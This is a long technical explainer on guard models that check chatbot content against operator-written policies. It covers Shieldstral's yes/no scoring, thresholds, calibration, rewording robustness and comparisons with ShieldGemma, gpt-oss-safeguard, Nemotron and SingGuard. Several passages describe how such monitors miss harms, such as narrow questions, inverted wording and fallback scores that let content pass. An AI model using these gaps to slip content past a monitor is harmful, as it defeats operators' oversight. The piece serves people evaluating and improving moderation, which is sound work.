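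Some rules require content to include something. In one of Mistral's examples, a user says they no longer see the point in anything, and the chatbot responds sympathetically and gives the number of a crisis line. The query asks whether the response fails to provide crisis resources or gives harmful advice. The score is 0.018, which correctly means "no". If the model had missed the words "fail to" and only checked for crisis resources, the answer should have been "yes". But the model might also return "no" for any sympathetic, harmless response. Running the query again with the crisis line deleted would test this, but the tutorial does not do so.

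An operator who checks a response against these rules while the chatbot is still writing it may flag it for lacking a phone number that would have come in the next sentence.

Negation in the document can also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues found that when a chatbot denied a statement or attributed it to someone else, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the statement as the chatbot's own view. Operators should therefore include test messages that quote or reject the prohibited content.

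One of the three sample questions at the start of Mistral's announcement is whether an image is safe to show to a minor. A high score on this question means "yes", so the image is acceptable. But the tutorial's sample code flags anything that scores above the threshold, so an operator who used it with this question would block harmless images and let harmful ones through.

The operator can fix this by subtracting the score from 1, since the scores for "yes" and "no" add up to 1. But the model may not treat "Is this safe?" and "Is this unsafe?" as exact opposites. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on both forms for images, and about 30% of the roughly 2,000 image question wordings were inverse, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" They describe no similar share for text. The simplest precaution is to word every question so that "yes" means "flag this".

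### Harms that nobody asks about

Content can be unsafe even when Shieldstral correctly answers "no". One of Calvi and colleagues' test examples asks whether a text about kidnapping describes "any form of deliberate physical harm", and the correct answer, according to the test, is "no". The researchers count kidnapping and physical violence as separate categories and designed the test to check whether a model can tell them apart.

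An operator might reasonably expect a question about "any form" of physical harm to cover kidnapping, which often involves force. If the operator asks only this question, a plan to abduct someone may pass, and that result would be correct by the standard of this test. The same precision that keeps an insult from counting as hate speech also means that a set of narrow questions can miss some harms.

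A guard with narrow coverage can miss a lot of harmful content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several guards on six sets of content with different kinds of harm. Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, including most of those in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories. It wrongly flagged only 3.8% of the harmless items, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought it was working very well. Some of the misses may have been ordinary errors on harms the policy did cover, so the 50.2% figure does not measure the coverage gap alone.

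With Shieldstral, the operator decides what the guard covers, and can reduce gaps in coverage by asking a broad question about general safety alongside the specific ones. The broad question may catch a kidnapping plan that a question about violence misses, but it won't enforce a rule specific to the product, such as a ban on cheating, unless the instruction includes that rule. The operator also needs people to read a random sample of the messages that passed every question, because the scores on the existing questions can't reveal a harm that none of them covers.

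### The same policy in different words

Two operators can word the same rule differently. Ideally the guard would give the same verdicts under both wordings, and several studies from 2026 tested whether other language models do this.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave general-purpose models a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". They then reworded the policy in three ways: restructuring its sentences, replacing words with equivalents, and moving its exceptions into a section at the start. Three people had to agree that each rewording kept the meaning. The researchers also ran the original policy several times, because these models sometimes give different verdicts on identical requests. They subtracted the rate of changed verdicts in these repeat runs from the rate after rewording,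 so a result can be slightly negative.

For comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The last column shows the share of verdicts that changed, with no baseline subtracted.

| Model | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
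| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models, though Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive to restructured sentences. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no effect beyond its baseline. Making the policy lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, while the rewordings changed about 10% at most. These figures do not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". The models clearly take account of the policy's meaning, but a change in 6% or 9% of verdicts is still a lot if the operator only tidied up the layout.

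The researchers also added irrelevant version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy, which changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. It would be sensible to keep such details out of Shieldstral's instruction field.

Hu reworded the instructions for four smaller general-purpose models on three sets of content, making 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the rewording did not change whether the model made more false alarms or more misses, but the error rates sometimes changed a lot. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate fell from 97% to 49%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 21% to 24%.

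Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and in four of the 12 combinations this reversed the main type of error. Shieldstral answers with words, so it has no letters to swap, but inverse questions could expose a similar weakness. If a model tends to answer "no" whatever the question, it will miss violations when "yes" means unsafe and raise false alarms when "yes" means safe.

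*Text2NGAC* (2026) shows that strict scoring can exaggerate the effect of rewording. It covers a different task, turning written rules about who may access which data into a formal policy. Rewording the rules sharply reduced one model's score, but about half of the drop came from the strict scoring method rather than the model's mistakes.

None of these studies tested Shieldstral. Calvi and colleagues varied the wording of questions in training so that the model would cope with different phrasings, which gives some reason to expect its verdicts to depend less on wording than those of a general-purpose model of its size. Their test of unfamiliar policies doesn't measure this, because it uses one fixed wording for each category. An operator can check by writing a rule in three or four ways, running each version on the same hundred or so labelled messages, and looking at the messages where the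 verdict changes. If there are many, the rule probably needs a clearer definition.

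## From a one-word answer to a score and a decision

A language model does not pick its next word directly. It first computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the higher the logit, the likelier the token. Shieldstral's safety score, s, uses only two of these numbers, z_yes for "yes" and z_no for "no":

s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential makes both quantities positive, and dividing by their sum gives a result between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_yes) turns the formula into

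s = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

so the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of 10 and 6 give the same score as logits of 3 and −1, and equal logits give 0.5.

In Mistral's tutorial, the question about hurting someone gets a score of 0.986. This corresponds to a difference of about 4.25, since exp(−4.25) ≈ 0.0143 and 1 ÷ 1.0143 ≈ 0.986, and makes "yes" about 70 times as likely as "no". A difference of 0.124 gives a score of only 0.531, with "yes" about 1.13 times as likely as "no".

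The score depends only on the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It would be 0.986 if the model gave them 70% and 1%, and also if it gave them 7% and 0.1% and put most of the probability on other answers. Training makes the second case unlikely because it rewards the model for putting all the probability on whichever of the two words is correct.

Mistral's sample code looks for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most likely tokens. If neither is there, the server version returns a score of 0.5, which does not exceed the default threshold, so the content passes. The local version divides zero by zero and stops with an error. With either version, an operator should treat the missing answer as a fault and hold the content for review.

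### Choosing a threshold

At the default threshold of 0.5, the software flags content whenever "yes" is more likely than "no". Mistral's tutorial shows the effect of other thresholds using the request for a scary story, which scored 0.531.

| Threshold | Logit difference needed to flag | Scary story (difference 0.124) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Above −0.85 | Flagged |
| 0.5 | Above 0 | Flagged |
| 0.7 | Above 0.85 | Passed |

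A lower threshold catches more borderline violations but raises more false alarms. Of the eleven scores the tutorial prints, only the scary story's is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the other ten verdicts would be the same at all three thresholds. Mistral chose mostly clear-cut examples, but if an operator's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 will change few verdicts. The operator might have to lower it to 0.05 to see a real difference.

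The score also doesn't measure how serious a violation is. The message that combined an insult with a threat scored 0.998 for harassment and only 0.798 for threats, although a threat is usually more serious than an insult. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.9 to act only on the worst content would keep the flag for the insult and lose the one for the threat.

### Strict wording and a strict threshold

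An operator can also make Shieldstral stricter by asking for a strict standard in the instruction. This wording is part of the model's input, so it can change the score. The operator's software applies the threshold after the model has finished, so the threshold changes only which scores count as flagged. Mistral's sample instruction includes the phrase "low tolerance threshold", which is easy to confuse with this numerical threshold but has no effect on the 0.5 in the code.

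Changing the threshold can't change the order of the scores. If a joke scores 0.60 and a real threat scores 0.55, any threshold that catches the threat also catches the joke. Rewording the policy question might reverse the order, because it can move each score by a different amount. But an operator who has stored the scores can try a new threshold without running the model again. After rewording the question, the operator has to score everything again, and the old threshold may no longer suit the new scores.

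It is unclear how much the strictness wording affects the model's scores. *Shieldstral* reports using strict instructions for training data such as jailbreak attempts, moderate ones for general safety and hate speech, and lenient ones for data on response quality. The model may have learned to apply three different standards, or it may have learned mainly that "strict" tends to appear alongside jailbreaks. Running the same content under strict and lenient instructions would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such test. An operator can run one on a few hundred messages and check whether the scores of borderline messages change.

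### Whether the score is a probability

If the score were the true probability that content breaks the policy, an operator could calculate the best threshold. Suppose a miss is λ times as costly as a false alarm, and a message has probability p of being a violation. Passing it costs λp on average and flagging it costs 1 − p, so flagging is cheaper when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, it is about 0.09.

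This works only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of the messages that score about 0.8, for example, break the policy. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the score for a "yes" and 1 minus the score for a "no". In each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, suppose one bin has 600 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% are correct, while the other has 400 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.70, and 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

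Mistral's announcement calls the score a "calibrated yes/no probability" that operators can use for thresholds or ranking. The technical paper doesn't test whether the score is calibrated. Calvi and colleagues use "calibrated" for decision boundaries that suit each training dataset, and for an intermediate version of the model that did well on standard benchmarks. They report F1, accuracy, precision and recall, which depend only on whether each score is above or below 0.5, so a violation that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. The model card gives no calibration figure either, so Mistral has published no measurement to support the claim.

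The training method gives some reason to expect the scores to be fairly well calibrated. Its objective, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a model minimises it by outputting the true probabilities for data like its training data. But the researchers made the final model by blending the weights of three others, and they describe no later step to adjust its scores.

They also duplicated "yes" examples to make up for a surplus of "no" examples, so violations are probably much more common in the training data than in most products. This matters a great deal for calibration. Suppose half the training examples were violations and the score was perfectly calibrated on them, so that 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of an operator's messages break the rule, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for a message that scores 0.9 are then 9 to 99, and only about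 8% of such messages would be violations. (This assumes that the violations and the harmless messages each resemble those in training.)

### What tests of other moderators found

Hu measured calibration in six general-purpose models and four guard models, but not in Shieldstral. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. On test sets that did not overlap with the guards' known training data, the guards were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Hu calculated the guards' confidence as Mistral does, from the relative weights of "yes" and "no" or of "safe" and "unsafe", so their average ECE is a reasonable first guess for Shieldstral. An average gap of 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would make the threshold formula unreliable. Hu also cites an earlier audit of nine guards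 that found overconfidence.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs of the six models, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful content. A single average can also hide a large difference in calibration between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged almost everything.

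Operators can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the logit difference by a constant T before converting it to a score. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Hu fitted T on half the data and found that scaling cut the general-purpose models' ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. If Shieldstral needed a T of 2.7, its score of 0.986 would fall to 0.83, and the threat's score would fall from 0.798 to 0.62.

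Hu notes that temperature scaling leaves the model's decisions unchanged, which is true at a threshold of 0.5 because dividing by T never changes which word is likelier. At a threshold of 0.7, the threat would go from flagged to passed, so an operator who rescales the scores has to choose the threshold again. Temperature scaling also can't correct for violations being rarer than in training, because that requires adding a constant to the logit difference. Both corrections need labelled examples from the operator's own traffic, and perhaps a separate set for each question. An operator who has those examples can skip calibration and use them to pick the threshold with the best balance of misses and false alarms.

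Mistral's other suggested use, ranking by confidence, works without calibrated scores as long as the model's mistakes are concentrated among its less confident verdicts. Hu tested this by setting aside the least confident half of each model's verdicts for human review and counting the errors in the rest. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B's fell only from about 32% to 25%. The four guards were not consistently better than the general-purpose models at ranking their errors. With Shieldstral, an operator could pass everything below 0.1, block everything above 0.9 and send the rest to human reviewers. Mistral hasn't published how Shieldstral's errors are distributed across scores, which would determine whether those cut-offs are sensible.

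### Decisions with more than two outcomes

A score near 0.5 shows that the model is uncertain but not why. The question may be vague, the content may be borderline, or a deciding fact may be missing. These causes call for different responses, and some guard models write out their reasoning partly to show which one applies.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, argue that a guard should choose how the main model helps as well as whether it helps. In their example, a user asks where the elevator is and attaches a picture that shows flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator could be dangerous, but a flat refusal is no use to someone who needs to get out. Their test, JudiBench, has four possible actions:

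- **Allow:** give ordinary help.
- **Warn:** help within limits, with a necessary warning or correction.
- **Review:** ask for clarification or check a fact before helping.
- **Refuse:** decline to give prohibited help.

The right response to the fire is a warning and directions to a safe exit. If the user asked about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the right action would be "review", because the type of extinguisher matters.

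JudiBench contains 2,371 user requests and 2,903 proposed answers, some with images, and a standard set of 15 written rules. Two people labelled each item independently, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Across the whole dataset, including the training portion, the first two labellers chose the same action 85.5% of the time. More than a third of their disagreements were between "allow" and "warn".

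The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four actions with equal weight. The table compares Shieldstral with JudiAct, a guard that the same researchers trained for this task, and with a rule that always answers "allow". The rule's scores follow from the number of items in each class.

| | Allow | Warn | Review | Refuse | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, requests | 55.66% | 7.07% | 14.63% | 10.50% | 21.96% |
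| Always "allow", requests | 60.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| JudiAct, requests | 82.86% | 76.23% | 61.25% | 80.76% | 75.28% |
| Shieldstral, answers | 69.35% | 4.88% | 1.34% | 3.01% | 19.65% |
| Always "allow", answers | 79.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.8% |
| JudiAct, answers | 90.34% | 67.67% | 46.32% | 80.50% | 71.21% |

On answers, Shieldstral did slightly worse than the rule that never intervenes, and its scores were the lowest of the eight models in the main comparison. The general-purpose models had an advantage because they wrote a short analysis before choosing from four options. For Shieldstral, He and colleagues used its own yes-or-no format, scoring each of the four actions separately and taking the one with the largest difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. Although this format matched its training, Shieldstral had been trained to judge whether content fits a description, and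 here it had to judge which response a set of rules required.

This method also depends on the scores for different questions being comparable. If Shieldstral tends to give one question higher scores than the others, the method will choose that question's action too often, even if each question on its own ranks the messages well. The results suggest that something like this happened. When the researchers used Shieldstral's ordinary safe-or-unsafe verdict to separate "allow" and "warn" from "review" and "refuse", its macro-F1 was 79.18% on requests and 74.47% on answers. A model that separates the cases that well should not have an F1 of 3% on "refuse", so much of the loss probably came from comparing the four scores.

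### Rebuilding the decision from several questions

An operator could avoid that comparison by giving each question its own threshold and letting ordinary software combine the answers. The rubric in *Guarding with Judgment* already puts the actions in order, which suggests three questions:

1. Does the request ask for help that the rules prohibit? If yes, refuse.
2. Is a fact missing that decides whether the rules allow this help? If yes, review.
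3. Would ordinary help need a safety warning? If yes, warn. Otherwise, allow.

One JudiBench case includes a photo of a lifting sling with torn fibres. If the user wants to hoist a crate with it, the answers should be no, no and yes, so the action is "warn". If the user only wants to show the unloaded sling in a lesson, all three answers should be no.

He and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The second question looks the hardest because it is about something missing from the document, while most of Shieldstral's training questions were about harm that is present. Even JudiAct, which was trained for this purpose, had its lowest F1 on "review". The third answer also doesn't specify what the warning should be about. That may matter less than it seems, because in the researchers' system the main model has the image and the request, so it finds the risk and writes the warning.

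The practical gain from four actions may also be smaller than it appears from the JudiBench scores. He and colleagues put each guard in front of the same main model and scored the answers that users would receive on nine public benchmarks. In this test, they used Shieldstral only to allow or refuse. The average score was 72.33% with no guard, 76.64% with Shieldstral and 78.89% with JudiAct. Both guards made the answers safer by a similar amount, but they differed more in usefulness. On the four benchmarks that also reward appropriate help, the average fell from 67.15% to 65.60% with Shieldstral and rose to 69.77% with JudiAct.

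The gap was much wider on one set of physical tasks in homes and workshops, where the danger comes from the combination of the scene and the instruction. Without a guard, the main model handled 5.53% of the unsafe cases correctly. Shieldstral raised this to 6.05% and JudiAct to 63.42%, but JudiAct also reduced the share of harmless tasks handled correctly from 97.63% to 68.95%.

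## Other guard models that read the policy at run time

Like Shieldstral, Google's earlier ShieldGemma (2024) takes a policy in its prompt and turns a "yes" or "no" into a score. By the time Mistral released Shieldstral, OpenAI, Nvidia and Ant Group also had guard models that accept an operator's own rules. Some of them write out their reasoning as well as giving a verdict.

### ShieldGemma's request

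*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three text guards with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 language models. To check a user's message, the operator's software sends the guard one prompt containing the message, a safety principle and a question about whether the message violates the principle.

| Part of the request | ShieldGemma, checking a user's message | Shieldstral |
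|---|---|---|
| Setting | A fixed line that casts the model as a policy expert | The instruction, which the operator writes |
| Rule | A titled prohibition, such as "No Hate Speech", with a definition | The query, a yes-or-no question |
| Question | Fixed: does the message violate the principle? | The query itself |
| Content | Text | Text, an image or both |
| Order | Content, principle, question | Instruction, query, document |
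| Answer used | First word, "Yes" or "No" | Single word, "yes" or "no" |

With ShieldGemma, the operator writes only the prohibition, so "yes" always means a violation. This prevents the mistake of asking whether an image is safe and then blocking every "yes". But the format is less flexible. To detect refusals, for example, an operator would have to write a rule that the chatbot must not refuse. ShieldGemma also has no separate field for context or strictness, although the operator could write both into the principle.

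The order of the parts in a prompt can affect how much computation a check takes. Software that runs language models can often save its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for other prompts that begin the same way. ShieldGemma's prompt has the message before the principle, so the model could process a long message once and check it against ten principles. A Shieldstral request has the document after the question, so the model has to process the document again for each of ten questions.

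ShieldGemma's score is

s = (exp(ℓ_yes ÷ T) + α) ÷ (exp(ℓ_yes ÷ T) + exp(ℓ_no ÷ T) + 2α)

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logarithms of the probabilities of the two words, T is a temperature and α is a small constant. Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 and α to 0 in their tests, which gives exactly Shieldstral's formula. A positive α pulls the score towards 0.5, and pulls harder when neither word is likely. Shieldstral's formula gives the same score to "yes" and "no" probabilities of 70% and 1% as to 7% and 0.1%. With α at 0.1, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.63, so the operator could see that in the second case the model was mostly inclined to answer something else.

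ShieldGemma's prompt also tells the model to explain its answer step by step after the first word. Google advises against using this explanation because the model has had no safety training for conversation. The explanation also cannot improve the verdict, because the model has already given it.

### Why sources disagree about ShieldGemma

Sources disagree on whether ShieldGemma's policy can be changed at run time. *Shieldstral* marks the model as adaptive in its table, meaning that the policy "is designed to be modified at inference time", but its discussion of the results names only Shieldstral, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 as adaptive. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma* says the model works from a free-text policy rather than a fixed taxonomy. However, Zhang and colleagues list ShieldGemma among the fixed-taxonomy guards, and Wu and colleagues record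 no support for custom categories. Wu and colleagues do credit PolyGuard and an earlier 8-billion-parameter Nvidia guard with custom categories, while Mistral marks both as non-adaptive.

Accepting a new policy in the prompt is a separate property from being trained to follow policies that change. ShieldGemma clearly has the first. To test it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Zeng and colleagues replaced Google's definitions with OpenAI's, and the 9-billion-parameter model reached an AUPRC of 0.907, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own classifier. It is hard to tell how much the new wording contributed without a run on the same data using Google's definitions.

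Google's training was much narrower, with 10,500 examples and six harm types: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. The model had to use the principle to some extent, because a hateful message could violate one principle and not another. But each harm type had a fixed definition, so the model could have learned to associate the title "No Hate Speech" with a familiar kind of text and make little use of the definition after it. An operator who kept the title but edited the definition to exempt news reports that quote slurs might then get mostly the same answers.

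*SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group's paper on its own guard model, describes this shortcut as a general weakness of guards trained on fixed labels. But a narrowly trained guard will not necessarily fail on a new rule. In Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies, ShieldGemma's F1 on kidnapping was 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for Shieldstral. ShieldGemma is adaptive in what an operator can put in the prompt, but most of its training was fixed, so sources that use either label are partly right.

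### Granite Guardian and structured policies

Zhang and colleagues also class IBM's Granite Guardian as a fixed-taxonomy guard. But *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM has since changed it to accept risks that users define in the prompt, without further training, and that an operator can use this feature to give the guard a full written policy.

They also propose a format for such policies, because they think free-form text is too ambiguous to enforce or test reliably. A policy file groups related risks and gives each one a description, a list of what a reply must not contain and a list of what it may contain. Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to disparage competitors. The first list might include unsupported claims that a rival's product is dangerous, and the second might include published prices. A Shieldstral operator could copy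 both lists into the instruction and then ask whether the reply breaks the rule.

The IBM format also specifies how the main model should reply, for example with an explicit refusal or a polite change of subject. Each risk can have an "exception", meaning an error code for the application to handle rather than an exemption from the rule. Version numbers let auditors see which policy was in force at a given time. Shieldstral's request has no place for any of this, so an operator would have to keep it elsewhere.

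### Guards that can reason first

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. It accepts only text. The operator supplies a written policy, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering with a verdict, a risk category or a list of broken rules. Zhang and colleagues tested five guards that accept policies, and only the two gpt-oss-safeguard models could return such a list for any policy. Their longest policies had 39 rules, and the policy and conversation together came to at most about 5,900 tokens. The model can therefore accept a whole policy document, but it may not apply it correctly.

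Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety has 4 billion parameters and accepts text and images. Codersera (2026), a website for developers, reports that this version added custom policies at run time and an optional written explanation of the verdict. Mistral tested it with reasoning turned off for Nvidia's built-in categories and set to high for custom ones, so custom categories take longer to check.

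Ant Group's SingGuard, from June 2026, also accepts text and images. Its policy is a list of rules, and each rule can be a short category name or a detailed description that includes its scope and exceptions. Operators can use the built-in taxonomy of more than 80 specific risks, select part of it or add their own rules. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, in most cases, the title of the rule that the content breaks.

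SingGuard has three modes. In fast mode it gives the verdict and the rule title without reasoning. In slow mode it gives a provisional verdict, summarises the content, marks every rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives a reviewed answer. Hybrid mode starts with a one-word verdict and continues to the reasoning only if the model's confidence is below a cut-off set by the operator. SingGuard measures confidence by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", much as Shieldstral computes its score. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, a verdict with a confidence of 0.70 triggers the rule-by-rule check.

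A model that gives its verdict before its reasoning may justify that first answer instead of checking it. To reduce this, the SingGuard team added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends 80% on whether the final verdict is correct and 20% on whether the model names the right rule. The team excluded the first word from this update, so the training improves the reasoning and the final answer without directly reinforcing the first guess.

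The SingGuard team also trained the model on policies that change. They edited rules by adding exemptions, widening their scope or requiring more evidence, and then relabeled the same content under the edited rules. Some labels changed from unsafe to safe because of a new exemption, and others changed from safe to unsafe. The team reports 74.15% accuracy under changing rules, compared with 64.65% for a general-purpose model.

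| Guard | Form of the policy | Reasoning | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | One principle per request | Not used | Score |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy, up to a whole document | Before the answer | Verdict, category or list of broken rules, with reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Built-in categories or a custom policy | Optional | Label, with optional reasoning |
| SingGuard | A list of rules, brief or detailed | Optional | Verdict and usually the broken rule, with optional reasoning |
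| Shieldstral | One question, with definitions in the instruction if needed | None | Score |

### The cost of written reasoning

gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 write out their reasoning before they answer. *Shieldstral* argues against this mainly because it delays the verdict. Each token of the reasoning takes another pass through the model, so at 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning add three seconds.

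Shieldstral's advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard is greatest when the operator has one rule. With 20 separate rules, Shieldstral needs 20 requests, each containing the full document, while gpt-oss-safeguard can take all 20 rules in one request and return a list. If the document is long and the reasoning short, Shieldstral's advantage could be much smaller than you would expect from the difference between one output token and 300. SingGuard can avoid some of this repetition by processing the content once and then checking many rules in parallel, while keeping each rule separate from the others.

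Most messages probably don't need a written analysis. The SingGuard team argues that long reasoning adds little accuracy when the rules are stable and the content is clear. An operator could combine two guards on the same principle as SingGuard's hybrid mode, using Shieldstral for every message and a reasoning guard only when Shieldstral's score is near the middle. If the reasoning guard costs 50 times as much per message and handles 10% of messages, the average cost is six times that of Shieldstral alone, compared with 50 times if the reasoning guard handled every message. However, messages that Shieldstral confidently misjudges would never reach the reasoning guard, and Hu found in tests that moderation models are often overconfident.

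### Long policies with exceptions

Reasoning should help most when the verdict depends on several conditions. For example, a policy might forbid a chatbot from recommending a dose of medicine unless it is quoting the printed label, and forbid even that if the patient is a child. A reasoning guard can check these conditions one at a time and use each result in the next step, while a guard that answers in one word has to evaluate them all in a single pass.

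Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort made little difference when the rules were independent, but it raised the matching score by 5.5 percentage points when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, and by 14.5 points when the policies also used invented concepts. These figures support the idea that reasoning helps with complicated policies, but they do not measure how much lower the score would be for a one-word answer given without reasoning, because the model still reasons at low effort.

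The gpt-oss-safeguard model reasons before it answers, but it still handled exceptions and conditions far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time than when they gave it the whole policy.

This result favours Shieldstral's one-question format, provided that the operator divides the policy correctly. It doesn't show whether Shieldstral could apply the resulting rules as well as gpt-oss-safeguard, which still reasoned about each one. A long policy can fit in Shieldstral's instruction field, within the 32,000 tokens of its training range, and still be too complicated to apply in one pass.

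### What a written reason is worth

A written reason can help an operator correct the policy. In one case from Wu and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless overview of investment products, with the explanation that it was unqualified financial advice. An operator who read this could add an exemption for general information. In another case, the model passed crude, sexually suggestive writing on the grounds that its comic, fictional framing was harmless. Here the operator could add a rule that such framing does not excuse the content.

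Shieldstral would return only a number in both cases. An operator who asks about each rule separately knows which question produced a high score, but not which sentence in the document caused it or how the model interpreted the question. To find out, the operator has to experiment, for example by deleting a sentence or changing a word and running the model again.

Explanations can also be wrong. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a guard called Octopus correctly flagged a prompt, the main model's reasoning and its response, but pointed to the wrong evidence. They also measured the word overlap between guards' explanations and passages that annotators had marked as evidence. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 9.9% and 12.6%, and the best guard scored 14.9%.

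These scores make the explanations look worse than they are, because the measure penalises every extra word. If a 100-word explanation contained the exact ten-word passage that the annotators had marked, its precision would be 10% and its recall 100%, for a score of about 18%. The scores show that the guards do not return clean quotations, but they do not show that most of the guards' reasons are wrong. An operator who needs evidence for an appeal or an audit should still compare the explanation with the original content.

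### What was new in Shieldstral

Custom policies for images also existed before Shieldstral. Google followed its text guard with ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model for images. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the model takes an image and a policy definition and returns the probability of "Yes" or "No". The *Transformers documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models, explains that operators can add their own policies or overwrite a built-in one by reusing its name. The library pairs every image with every policy, so ten images and three policies make 30 prompts.

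Checking both text and images with Google's guards requires two models. Shieldstral uses the same three fields for text, images and combinations of the two. Nemotron 3.5 and SingGuard also handle both, but unlike them, Shieldstral normally outputs a continuous score. This is mostly a convenience, since SingGuard computes a similar number internally for its hybrid mode.

The models differ more clearly in their training data. Mistral used about 54.1 million examples, roughly 17 times as many as SingGuard's 3.1 million and 5,000 times as many as ShieldGemma's 10,500. These totals exaggerate the difference in variety, because Mistral counts each pairing of a question with a piece of content as an example and repeats some content with reworded questions.

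Mistral and Ant Group both trained their guards on content whose correct label depends on the rule in the prompt. Ant Group rewrote the rules themselves, including their exemptions. Mistral mainly paired the same content with questions about closely related harms, such as two kinds of violence, where one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". Mistral's guard was therefore trained extensively to tell similar rules apart, but *Shieldstral* describes no comparable training on exemptions.

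## How training teaches the model to answer the question asked

### How a guard can ignore the question

Suppose a company trains a guard on texts paired with questions about harm. Each harmful text comes with a question about the harm it contains, so the correct answer is "yes" for every harmful text and "no" for every safe one. The guard can then get every example right by judging only whether the text is harmful and ignoring the question. If an operator later asks it whether an insult contains financial advice, it may well answer "yes".

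Ordinary training does not correct this habit. The loss for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and training reduces the average. A model that detects harm perfectly but ignores the question already has a loss near zero. But if the same insult also appears with the question about financial advice and the answer "no", a model that ignores the question must give both examples the same score. Its best option is 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each. A model that uses the question and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05.

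Image guards show this failure clearly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images, with an average of 7.55 prompts per image containing different policies. All but three images were acceptable under some of their policies and not under others. The policy shift score (PSS) uses pairs of prompts that have opposite correct verdicts for the same image, and counts a pair only if the model gets both right.

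| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the researchers' own guard | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right about a quarter of the time. A PSS of 3.2% therefore suggests that the guard nearly always gave the two prompts the same verdict. Song and colleagues conclude that such guards can often detect risky images but don't change their verdict when the policy changes. The second claim has better support than the first, because GuardReasoner's accuracy was only 52.2%, and a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67% if about half the cases were violations.

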